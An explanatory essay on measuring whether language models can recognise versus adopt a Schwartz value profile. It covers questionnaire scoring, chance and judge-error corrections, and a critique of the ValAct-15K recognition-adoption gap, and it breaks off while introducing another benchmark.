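# Can language models express a requested value profile, or only recognise one?

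## What is a value profile, and what can a model be asked to do with one?

A value profile states, in words or scores, how strongly someone holds each of a set of values. Psychologists use such profiles to compare people and countries. More recently, researchers have begun to give them as instructions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a model may be told to answer as a person who puts safety first and cares little for adventure. A model might be able to pick out which of several sentences expresses a concern for safety without being able to choose, write or hold a conversation as someone with that concern, and researchers test these abilities separately.

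Much of this work borrows its list of values from Shalom H. Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), defines a value as a desirable goal that matters to a person across situations and that the person uses to judge actions, policies and other people. This breadth separates values from attitudes. A wish that the government would fight rising prices comes and goes with inflation, while a concern for security should outlast it. People also rank their values, which matters because almost any action serves some values and conflicts with others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict somewhat with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

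He derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of dealing with other people, and what groups need to survive. The table lists the values in order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | What the person wants | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently, to create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
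| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
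| Tradition | To respect the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible because a person can usually pursue both through the same action. Someone who works for success, for example, often gains authority too. Opposite values conflict. Stimulation opposes tradition, for instance, because seeking novelty undermines old customs. Two axes summarise these conflicts. One runs from openness to change (independence and new experience) to conservation (order, self-restraint and resistance to change). The other runs from self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own success and dominance) to self-transcendence (concern for others). According to Schwartz (2022), people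 everywhere experience both conflicts.

The borders between the ten values are partly a convenience. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful. A later version of the ten-value theory has 19 values, with security split into personal and societal security.

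The ten values in the circle do not vary independently, which matters when testing a model. Schwartz expects the link between values and any other trait to weaken step by step around the circle. Religiosity, for example, correlates most positively with tradition and least positively with hedonism, with the other values in between. A convincing portrayal of a security-minded person should therefore reflect all ten values, including fairly high conformity and low stimulation, even if the request mentions only security.

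### From ratings to scores

The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), a series of short portraits of people. One describes someone who wants to live in secure surroundings and avoids danger. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Nothing in the portraits identifies them as a test of values. Schwartz has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because people who start from themselves think of many traits that the portrait lacks and may miss the likeness in values.

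The PVQ-40 has 40 portraits. The PVQ-21 has 21, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. The European Social Survey, a cross-national survey that began in 2002, used the PVQ-21 for eleven rounds. A 20-item scale with shorter, gender-neutral portraits replaces it from the 2025–26 round (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025, *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*).

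GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the PVQ-21, sets out the scoring. The researcher first makes sure that 6 stands for "very much like me". (The survey's own answer card runs the other way, so a rating of 2 becomes 5.) The remaining steps fit in one line:

score for a value = mean rating of that value's portraits − mean rating of all portraits

Take two invented respondents. Anna's 21 ratings average 4.0 and Ben's average 5.0. Three of their ten values come out as follows.

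| Value | Anna's ratings | Mean | Score | Ben's ratings | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Benevolence | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Stimulation | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Anna and Ben gave the security portraits identical ratings, but Ben rates nearly everything highly. Subtracting his mean rating shows that security is only slightly above his average, and behind benevolence. For Anna, security ranks first of the three values. Researchers call this correction centring. Schwartz's reasons for it are that people use rating scales differently and that behaviour follows from trade-offs between values rather than from the level of any one value. Borg and Bardi describe centring, or a statistical equivalent, as normal practice in research on values.

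Centring removes information about how strongly a respondent endorses the values overall. A respondent who marks 6 throughout and one who marks 2 throughout both score zero on all ten values, although they may differ in how much they care about anything. Because centring subtracts each respondent's own average, the ten scores also cannot all be positive. Asking a model for someone who holds all ten values very strongly therefore doesn't specify a centred profile.

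### How to ask a model for a profile

The simplest request names one dominant value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) begins its request with "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values security" and adds a definition that mentions family security, national security and social order. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the value's name and uses a phrase from another questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for one form of conformity. Requests like these are easy to check but a little unnatural. *Teaching Values to Machines* cites research on human populations in which up to 53 per cent of people had no single dominant value.

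A description in words can cover several values and how they relate to one another. An invented example is "She wants a settled life and a safe income, would give up either for her children, and has no interest in status." A novelist or an ordinary user would probably describe a value profile this way. The description ranks benevolence above security and puts power near the bottom, but it doesn't specify how far apart they are, and it doesn't cover the remaining values.

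A list of scores makes the distances between values explicit, but a security score of 5.5 means something different for Anna than for Ben, so the request has to state whether the scores are raw or centred. The model then has to turn numbers into conduct, which few texts written by people do. Yehudai and colleagues also used an indirect form of this request, in which they showed the model a completed PVQ and left it to infer the priorities behind the ratings.

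A persona does not state values directly. Rozen and colleagues gave models an age, gender, occupation and hobby, or only a title and surname, or a sketch of two or three sentences, such as one of a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her career and her friends. The model has to infer the values, which makes the result hard to judge. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who gardens could hold almost any value profile. If a model portrays him as a thrill-seeker, a researcher would need data on what such people value to call that wrong, and even then an average for bookkeepers would not establish the values of one bookkeeper. Fictional characters are somewhat easier to judge because the book is evidence of what they care about.

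### One value, four tasks

Suppose that Mara has a permanent post with the town council. A start-up offers her a third more pay on a one-year contract, and she asks for advice. There are four possible replies:

- Accept, because a new field will make life more interesting.
- Stay, unless the firm offers a permanent contract.
- Accept, and use the better title to build a career.
- Find out first how the move would affect the colleagues who rely on her.

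In **recognition**, the model sees these replies and has to pick the one that best expresses security. The right answer is to stay. In the reverse version of the task, the model sees one reply and has to pick which of the ten values it expresses.

**Adoption** keeps the same situation and replies but changes the instruction. The model is now asked to answer as a person who values security above everything else, and to choose what that person would do. The expected answer is still to stay. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ValAct-15K that pairs these two tasks, using situations from requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a separated parent objects that the other parent is about to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner without any discussion. Each of the four actions offered expresses a different value. Both tasks give the model the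 target value's name, a definition and descriptions from the PVQ, so they differ mainly in whether the model identifies the value or plays someone who holds it.

In **generation**, the model has to write its own answer to Mara without the four replies, and work out for itself what security implies for her. A good answer might run: "I'd keep the council job until they put a permanent contract in writing. A third more pay for twelve months doesn't cover a year without work." This advice is based on security, though the reply never uses the word. A reply that calls security very important and then suggests that Mara follow her heart mentions the value without applying it. Because there is no answer key, a human reader or a judge model (a language model that scores the text of another) has to decide how much security the reply expresses. Recognition and generation scores can therefore differ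 because of method as well as ability.

**Maintenance** means keeping to the profile after the first good answer. Mara replies that the advice is timid and that all her friends would take the job. Ten messages later she asks for holiday ideas, then for an opinion on whether her son may cycle to school alone, and finally for a choice from a list instead of a paragraph. The model passes if the same priorities still shape its answers. It doesn't have to give the cautious answer every time, because Schwartz allows that a person's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. A security-minded woman may well book a week in the mountains, though she would probably still check the insurance.

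### Questionnaires in role

One common test doesn't exactly fit any of the four tasks. The researcher requests a profile and has the model fill in a values questionnaire as the person described. Yehudai and colleagues do this with the PVQ-40. (Without such a request, the answers give the model's default profile.) As in recognition and adoption, the model reads sentences it did not write. But it has to rate every portrait in the questionnaire from 1 to 6 instead of picking one option, and the portraits cover all ten values, including those the request didn't mention.

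If the request asks for someone who values safety and social order, a high rating for the portrait of a person who wants secure surroundings may show little more than a match between similar words. Rozen and colleagues partly guard against this by taking the wording of their requests from a different questionnaire than the one the model fills in. A low rating for the portrait of an adventurer is more informative, because the model had to infer that a person devoted to security tends not to chase risks, but neither rating shows what the model would write to Mara.

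How much of this matters depends on the use. Some social scientists want models to stand in for survey respondents, and if the survey consists of closed questions, answers in role may be all they need. An interview study also needs generation. A writer who uses a model to voice a character needs both generation and maintenance, and gets almost nothing from a model that can only label the character's values correctly. With a personal assistant, the profile is usually the user's, so the assistant should give a cautious person advice that suits them, without pretending to be cautious itself. Huang and colleagues point out that people already ask language models about careers, money and study, and most of those questions, like Mara's, come without a list of options.

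## How is a gap between recognising and generating measured?

Suppose a model recognises that staying in the council job best expresses security, but picks the reply about building a career when it has to answer Mara as a security-minded person. On this item recognition succeeds and adoption fails. Averaged over many items, the difference is the recognition-generation gap:

gap = recognition score − adoption score (or generation score), on matched items

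Matched items share the same situation, requested value and, where there are any, answer options. Without matching, a gap may only mean that one set of questions was harder. Matching also simplifies the arithmetic, because items the model gets right both times or wrong both times cancel out. If a model gets 60 of 1,000 items right only in recognition and 40 right only in adoption, the gap is 2 percentage points. The 60 and the 40 are also worth reporting, because the gap can be near zero even when a hundred answers change with the instruction.

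### Allowing for guesses

A model that picks blindly among four replies is right a quarter of the time. Suppose it knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

On this scale, 0 matches blind guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. Huang and colleagues report an average recognition accuracy of 88.7 per cent on the four-option items of ValAct-15K, which becomes (0.887 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.849. The correction also widens a 3-point gap between two four-option tasks to 4 points.

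Correcting for chance matters more when the tasks have different numbers of options. The same 88.7 per cent on yes-or-no questions would be only 0.774 after correction, because random guessing scores 50 per cent. Sometimes the baseline is higher than random guessing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ask models whether a proposed answer to a factual question is true. If nine in ten proposed answers are true, a model that always agrees scores 90 per cent, so they subtract the best score a model could get by always giving the same answer.

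Free-text replies also need a baseline, although there are no options to guess from. A model with no instructions about values may well write kind advice, so some of its replies would pass as benevolent. A sensible baseline is how often a scorer finds the value in replies the model wrote without being asked to express it. This baseline may be high for benevolence and is probably close to zero for power.

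### Which ability comes first?

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), an early paper by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed that the gap runs in the opposite direction, with models generating better than they understand. Training rewards a model for reproducing expert-like text, so the model may learn to produce such text without learning to judge it, whereas people nearly always learn to judge first.

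The hypothesis is that when a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person should score clearly higher on understanding. This compares the model with people, whereas the gap defined above compares the model's recognition with its own generation. A model could therefore fit the hypothesis and still recognise better than it generates, as long as it is far enough behind people at recognising.

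The researchers tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses to tasks from 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense, and separately picked the correct response from a list. Crowd workers judged both the models' responses and human-written ones, and also did the picking task themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better responses than people but was worse at picking the correct one. Picking accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were far off topic, but did so only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

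In the interrogative test, a model wrote a text and then answered questions about it. For example, it wrote an article from a summary and then had to pick the summary that fitted the article. The models often made mistakes, and people who read the same articles did better. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would do even better on their own texts. The equivalent for values would be to ask a model which value its own letter to Mara expressed.

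Later work has found gaps in both directions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time, but after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of requests to write an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

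The same study shows how correcting for guessing can reverse the comparison between classifying and writing. It reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for writing them. But classification was a yes-or-no task, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate so that chance performance would equal 1. The raw error rate for classification was about 28 per cent, which is lower than the rate for writing.

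Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested whether the models could confirm and produce them after each pass through the training sentences. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to confirm them. *GuessBench* (2025) found the opposite gap with images from the game Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a named object in 80 per cent of a sample of 100 cases, but named the object in players' builds only 40 per cent of the time. The standard for pictures was fairly generous, since they only had to contain the right things and look as if someone could have built them in the game.

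I don't think these results support a general rule about which ability comes first. The size and even the direction of a gap depend on how hard the researcher makes the recognition and generation tasks. In a values test, the designer can make recognition easier or harder by changing the incorrect options. Security is easy to tell from stimulation but harder to tell from conformity, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found that when models mislabelled a value, they chose a neighbouring one 50.9 per cent of the time, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain labels would predict.

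### Scoring a text that has no answer key

Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts and computations, which have checkable answers, from aesthetic cases, in which people recognise quality they could not produce but nobody can measure it objectively. A letter meant to express the value of security is close to the aesthetic case. Researchers score such letters in three main ways.

The most direct method is to have people read the text and name its main value, or rate how strongly it expresses each of the ten, ideally without knowing which value the model had been told to express. This is slow, and raters disagree. When Chetvergov and colleagues had two people label each of 1,000 short Russian texts, the pair chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of them. Even careful raters can disagree, because one action often serves several values. Rating all ten values records this overlap, which a single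 label leaves out.

A judge model is much cheaper and can score thousands of texts, but it has its own weaknesses. In *Value Compass Benchmarks*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that large commercial models lean towards common values when they label text, and that small models trained for the task perform poorly on unfamiliar wording. Their scorer combines the two. A large model first reduces the reply to a simple idea, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a small trained model then assigns that idea to a value, in this case achievement.

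The third method doesn't require a rater or judge to read new text. The researcher prepares several replies to the same question, each expressing a different value, and computes the probability the model assigns to each one. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does this for eight open models. If a model has taken on a profile that values security, it should assign a higher probability to the cautious reply than it did before. The researcher must control carefully for length and style, because a long or oddly worded reply is improbable whatever value it expresses. The method doesn't show whether the model would ever write anything like the prepared replies.

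### What a fallible judge does to the score

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a finding. A model writes 1,000 texts, and 900 of them express the requested value. The judge names the right one of ten values 68.3 per cent of the time, the average that Chetvergov and colleagues report for 20 models, and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. It confirms about 615 of the 900 good texts. Of the 100 texts that express some other value, it mistakes three or four for the requested one. The measured rate is:

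0.9 × 0.683 + 0.1 × (0.317 / 9) = 0.618

So a true rate of 90 per cent is measured as about 62 per cent. If the same model scored 90 per cent on recognition, which is scored against an answer key, the researcher would report a 28-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. Let θ be the true rate, *q*₁ the chance that the judge accepts a text that deserves it, and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a text that doesn't. Then:

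measured rate = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (measured rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the illustration *q*₁ is 0.683 and *q*₀ is about 0.965, and the second line recovers the 90 per cent. Judge error can also bias scores upward. A judge that wrongly accepts 30 per cent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones overstates the score of any model whose true score is below 75 per cent. Judge error also shrinks the measured differences between models. With the judge in the illustration, a true difference of 20 points would be measured as 13.

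*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence from an imperfect test. The correction requires texts that both people and the judge have labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such texts bring the uncertainty interval below 10 points. The worse the judge, the more the correction magnifies random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that researchers routinely report judge scores without a correction or an interval.

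Values raise two further difficulties. First, Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, but human labels of values are unsettled. Second, judges make some mistakes more often than others. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of benevolence texts as universalism. A model that portrayed both values equally well would therefore seem much worse at universalism, so each value needs its own error rates.

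### Keeping only the items the model recognised

It seems reasonable to leave out items on which the model failed to recognise the value, since a model can hardly act on a value that it has misread. Huang and colleagues do this in one of their analyses. The filter can produce a fall where there is no gap, as a second illustration shows. Suppose that recognition and adoption are each 88.7 per cent accurate and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 items, the expected counts are:

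| | Adoption right | Adoption wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition right | 787 | 100 |
| Recognition wrong | 100 | 13 |

The gap is zero across all the items. If a researcher keeps only the 887 items in the top row, which were chosen because recognition was right on them, recognition is 100 per cent accurate. Adoption is right on 787 of them, or 88.7 per cent, so it seems to have fallen by 11.3 points. This happens because the filter removes unlucky answers from the recognition condition but leaves them in the adoption condition. Filtering on adoption instead would make recognition seem to fall by the same 11.3 points.

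Independent errors are an extreme assumption, because some situations are confusing under either instruction. The more the errors overlap, the smaller the artificial fall, and it would disappear if they occurred on exactly the same items. A filtered result is therefore hard to interpret without the full table.

The filter distorts the comparison less when models get nearly everything right on the first task. Mancoridis and colleagues also kept only the concepts a model had defined correctly, but models defined 94.2 per cent correctly. Even if errors on the two tasks were independent, the filter would explain only about 6 points of the 40-point shortfall in writing examples.

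### Knowing a value and living up to it

Before these comparisons, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) criticised the two kinds of test then in common use: questionnaires written for people, and questions about whether an action is morally acceptable. They argued in *DeNEVIL* that both test whether a model knows about values, not whether its behaviour conforms to them. A model can give the answer it has learned people like, or it may have seen a published questionnaire during training. They proposed letting the model respond to an everyday situation in its own words, then using a separate classifier to check whether the response respects a given principle.

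Yao and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, later compared the approaches on Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used the five dimensions of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) instead of Schwartz's ten values. Both models scored very high on moral judgements and questionnaires, but much lower when they had to write. Yao and colleagues concluded that judgement tests and questionnaires overestimate how well models conform to values.

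The comparison supports their caution, but the drop is not a gap as defined above. The written task used different items from the judgements and questionnaires, and it relied on an automatic scorer, whereas the other tests had fixed answers. The experiment also tested the models' default behaviour, without asking them to take on a profile. A model that behaves badly by default might still portray a kind person convincingly when asked.

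### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with matched items in every condition. For generation, the researcher removes the options but keeps the situation and the requested value. It also helps if the judge labels the prepared options, mixed in with the model's texts. People have already checked which value each option expresses, so the judge's mistakes on them give a first estimate of its error rates.

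The recognition and adoption prompts should be equally long and detailed. Several of Huang and colleagues' adoption prompts are longer than their recognition prompts, and one adds instructions to think and feel as someone who puts the value first. The extra text might help or distract the model. A closer pair would be "Which reply best expresses security?" and "Which reply would a person devoted to security choose?"

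People should take the same test in both conditions, because they may also find it easier to pick out a value than to answer as someone who holds it. If so, a similar gap in a model would be unremarkable. Existing human baselines cover only part of this. Two experts in Huang and colleagues' study picked the intended action on 91.3 per cent of a sample of 50 questions, but the study did not have people answer in role. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood a concept would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not measure how often people make them.

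Finally, anyone who filters the items by whether the model got them right in one condition should also filter by the other. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 items right in both conditions, 120 right only in recognition and 60 right only in adoption. The gap is 6 points. If we keep only the items it got right in recognition, adoption shows an apparent fall of 13.8 points. If we keep only those it got right in adoption, recognition shows an apparent fall of 7.4 points. The two falls differ because the gap is real, but a researcher who published only the first would report more than double the actual gap.

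## Do models do worse when told to hold a value than when told to pick it out?

In the one experiment that compares the two instructions on the same items, Huang and colleagues found that four models scored slightly lower when told to hold a value (adoption) than when told to pick it out (recognition). Gemini-2.5-Pro had the largest fall, averaging 3.9 per cent. They attribute the difference to a resistance to role-play. Whether they are right depends on how well models recognise values and on what else changed between the two instructions.

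### Naming the value in a text

Chetvergov and colleagues tested the harder form of recognition, in which the model reads a text and has to name the value. They used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. In one text, the writer insists that people must study and gain knowledge on their own, and the right answer is self-direction. The prompt named the ten values without definitions or examples, and the model had to rank the three that fitted best.

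The 20 models in the main analysis put the right value first 68.3 per cent of the time and included it among their three choices 89.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 10 and 30 per cent, so the figures corrected for chance are about 65 and 85. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, put the right value first on 85.9 per cent of the texts.

When a model wrongly ranked a neighbouring value first, it ranked the right one second or third in 87.5 per cent of cases. When it ranked a more distant value first, the figure was only 47.2 per cent. The models seem to find the right part of the circle fairly reliably but have trouble ordering the values within it.

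Several of the common mistakes run mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value named instead | Share of texts | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

To find out why, Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts that at least half of the models had misread in the same way. The models tended to mistake fairness to everyone for kindness to particular people, and inherited custom for obedience. When a text was about following a rule, they identified the value as the safety that the rule brings. They also read protective control as a wish to dominate, and so labelled security as power. The exception in the table is stimulation and hedonism, which models confuse in both directions, perhaps because exciting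 things are often pleasant.

Averages over the 20 models hide large differences in which values each model confused. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake on 66 per cent of the stimulation texts. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families, so a researcher can't assume that a new model will confuse the same values as its predecessor.

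Doubtful labels in the answer key explain little of this shortfall. Two other language models produced the key, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which both agreed. People then labelled the texts independently, using definitions and examples, and their individual choices matched the key 78.1 per cent of the time. On the 611 texts where both human annotators confirmed the key, the tested models were still right on the first attempt only 70.6 per cent of the time. The choice of texts probably raised the models' scores, since two labelling models are more likely to agree on a clear example than on an ordinary remark.

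### Choosing one of four actions

ValAct-15K uses the easier form of recognition, in which the model is given the value and has to pick the option that expresses it. Huang and colleagues collected Reddit posts from 2020 to 2025 about work, money, education, relationships and ethical questions. Three language models screened the posts by vote, removing those with too little detail to support several courses of action. The researchers kept 600 situations from each of the five areas, or 3,000 in total.

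GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 then each wrote ten actions for every situation, one per value. Each action could be at most two sentences long and could not mention its benefits. The researchers split the 20 actions for each situation into five items with four options each, which produced 15,000 items in total.

The dispute about a three-year-old and a new partner, mentioned earlier, is the example they print. The parents separated two years ago and mostly get along. According to the parent who wrote the post, they agreed last year to talk before introducing their son to anyone new. The father denies this and plans to take the boy to his girlfriend's house at the weekend, where there will be a bouncy castle in the garden. The options, in shortened form, are:

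- A: Use your position as a parent to insist on a say in future plans that involve new partners.
- B: Suggest a meeting with the father to go over the agreement and make it clearer.
- C: Think about how much your son will enjoy the bouncy castle, and less about the introduction.
- D: Remind the father of the family traditions you both agreed to keep.

Huang and colleagues don't list which value each option in this item represents, but most are easy to guess. A looks like power, C like hedonism and D like tradition. D contains the word "traditions", so a model could identify its value by matching words. B is harder to place, because clarifying an agreement could serve security, conformity or benevolence.

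Answering an item like this is easier than choosing among all ten values, because the values a model is most likely to confuse with the target are often missing. If the four values in each item are drawn at random, about 42 per cent of the items contain neither of the target's neighbours on the circle. The prompts also define the value and describe people who hold it. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 68.3 per cent in the Russian study and the 88.7 per cent that the four models in ValAct-15K averaged on recognition.

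That 88.7 per cent may be close to the highest score possible on the test. The two experts scored only 91.3 per cent, so a few answers in the key are probably debatable. But their score comes from a sample of 50 items, so it could be off by five points or more.

GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 were also among the four models tested, so they sometimes had to recognise actions they had written. This could raise their scores, but it should do so under both instructions and therefore have little effect on the gap. Huang and colleagues also found that models had no consistent preference for actions written by one or the other. Gemini, which had the largest fall, wrote none of the actions.

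Benevolence was the value that models recognised most often in the Russian texts, at 81.8 per cent, but one of the two hardest in ValAct-15K, at about 83.5 per cent against an average of 88.7. A likely reason is that models readily call things benevolent. This helps when they have to label a text that really is about benevolence, but not when they have to find the benevolent action among four pieces of advice, several of which may sound kind.

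### How the two instructions differ

Huang and colleagues call their recognition condition Value Selection and their adoption condition Value Adoption. One Selection prompt describes the value and the situation, then asks which action best reflects the value. The closest Adoption prompt gives the same information but first tells the model that it is a person who deeply embodies the value. It then asks which action the model would choose as someone who "lives and breathes" that value. The model answers both prompts with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't test whether models can write their own responses in role.

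The Adoption and Selection tasks use identical items, but their instructions differ in more than the request to play a role. Huang and colleagues describe the instructions as identical too in their introduction. Several Adoption prompts are longer, and one tells the model to ignore general ethics, personal opinion and social norms, while no Selection prompt contains a similar instruction. This instruction could help a model by ruling out the sensible-sounding answer it would normally give, or it could draw attention to a conflict the model would otherwise have ignored.

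The two sets of prompts also overlap. Two of the five Adoption prompts still ask for the action that "best reflects" the value or the outlook of someone who holds it, so a model can treat them as recognition questions with a preamble. One Selection prompt begins by telling the model to make a decision based on the value, which is close to asking it to act on that value. This overlap should make the measured gap smaller than it would be if the two sets were more distinct.

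A further difference is easy to miss. Three questions are possible about the same four options:

1. Which action best expresses hedonism?
2. Which action would a person devoted to hedonism choose?
3. You are a person devoted to hedonism. Which action do you choose?

The first question tests recognition, the second asks for a prediction about someone else, and the third tests adoption. ValAct-15K mostly compares the first with the third, which changes both the task, from interpreting an action to predicting a person's behaviour, and the person, from someone else to "you". Only a drop in performance between the second and third questions would point specifically to trouble with playing a role.

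### How large is the fall?

Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini's 3.9 per cent fall is an average over the ten values, and its largest fall was 6.6 per cent, for achievement. They plot the other three models' falls in a chart and call Gemini's the largest, but give no separate figures for the other three in the text.

The paper also doesn't specify whether these falls are in percentage points or percentages of the Selection score, but it makes little difference. If Gemini scored 88.7 per cent in Selection, losing 3.9 per cent of that score would mean a fall of 3.5 points. Losing 6.6 per cent of a score of 83.5 would mean a fall of 5.5 points. If the figures are percentage points, correcting for guessing increases Gemini's average fall to 5.2 points.

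No model's score fell further than Gemini's, so the four models must still have averaged at least about 84.8 per cent in Adoption. A model told to live by a value therefore chooses the intended action on roughly 17 items out of 20. This suggests that models can usually adopt a requested value, at least when someone else has written the options.

Huang and colleagues call all the differences statistically significant and point to the size of the test, which used 75,000 queries (3,000 situations, five items for each and five wordings of each prompt). These queries are not independent. A model that misunderstands the quarrel about the bouncy castle, for example, may get several of the five items about it wrong, and will probably repeat each mistake across the five wordings.

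By a rough calculation, the difference between two scores near 87 per cent would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points if all 75,000 answers in each condition were independent, and about 1.7 points if each situation contributed only one independent answer. The true margin is somewhere between these figures, or even lower because both conditions use the same items. Gemini's average fall is well outside either margin. A one-point fall in another model would be significant with the smaller margin but not with the larger, so the evidence that Gemini's score fell is stronger than the evidence that every model's did.

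The 6.6 per cent for achievement needs more caution than the average because it is the largest of Gemini's ten results, and the largest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

When Huang and colleagues kept only the items that a model had answered correctly in Selection, the fall was up to 10 per cent. As the previous section showed, this filter can create a fall even where no gap exists, so the 10 per cent is not a better estimate of the gap than the unfiltered figures. It could still be informative if we knew how many answers changed from wrong to right. Suppose that the 10 per cent and the unfiltered fall of 6.6 points both belong to Gemini on achievement, and that its Selection score there was 83.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 items, about 84 would have gone from right to wrong and only about 18 from wrong to right, which would be good evidence of a real gap. But the two figures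 may come from different models or values, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

### Is it resistance to role-play?

The drop in accuracy alone cannot show that models know what to do but are unwilling to do it, which is how Huang and colleagues present it. A model could give the same wrong answer because it resists the role, loses track of a long prompt, or interprets the person differently from the researchers.

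The checks on wording support a real difference between the conditions. Huang and colleagues had five language models each revise the original prompts, and averaged the results. Scores varied little between wordings. The standard deviation was 1.8 per cent of the mean in Selection and 1.7 per cent in Adoption, compared with 9.3 per cent when models filled in the PVQ. For a score of 88.7 per cent, a standard deviation of 1.8 per cent of the mean is about 1.6 points, so one badly worded prompt out of five is unlikely to have caused Gemini's fall.

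These checks measure variation within each condition, so they cannot rule out an effect from a feature that most of the Adoption prompts share, such as their greater length or their talk of identity. The researchers also repeated the Selection task with each of the other three values in an item as the target, and again the scores barely changed. They did not do the same for Adoption, even though the unexplained errors are there.

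Another problem is the answer key. In Selection, the right answer is the action that a model wrote to express the value. Huang and colleagues use the same key in Adoption, where the question is what a person would do. But in Schwartz's theory everyone holds all ten values in different strengths, so a woman who values pleasure most might still ask for a meeting when her former partner breaks an agreement about their son. If the target is hedonism and the model chooses the meeting (option B) for her, ValAct-15K counts an error, though many readers would find her more believable than a woman who thinks only about the bouncy castle.

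This may affect achievement more than other values. A parent can be very ambitious at work without responding to a family quarrel in a distinctively ambitious way, but GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had to invent an ambitious response to every situation. Some of these responses probably express achievement clearly, even though few ambitious people would choose them.

### "You" or "that person"?

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varies the grammatical person more directly. It collects 345 long dilemmas with serious consequences from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank employee called Carole enters a $100 cheque as $1,000 and overpays the customer by $900 in cash. She will lose her job if her manager reports the loss, and the question is whether the branch may take the money back from the customer's account.

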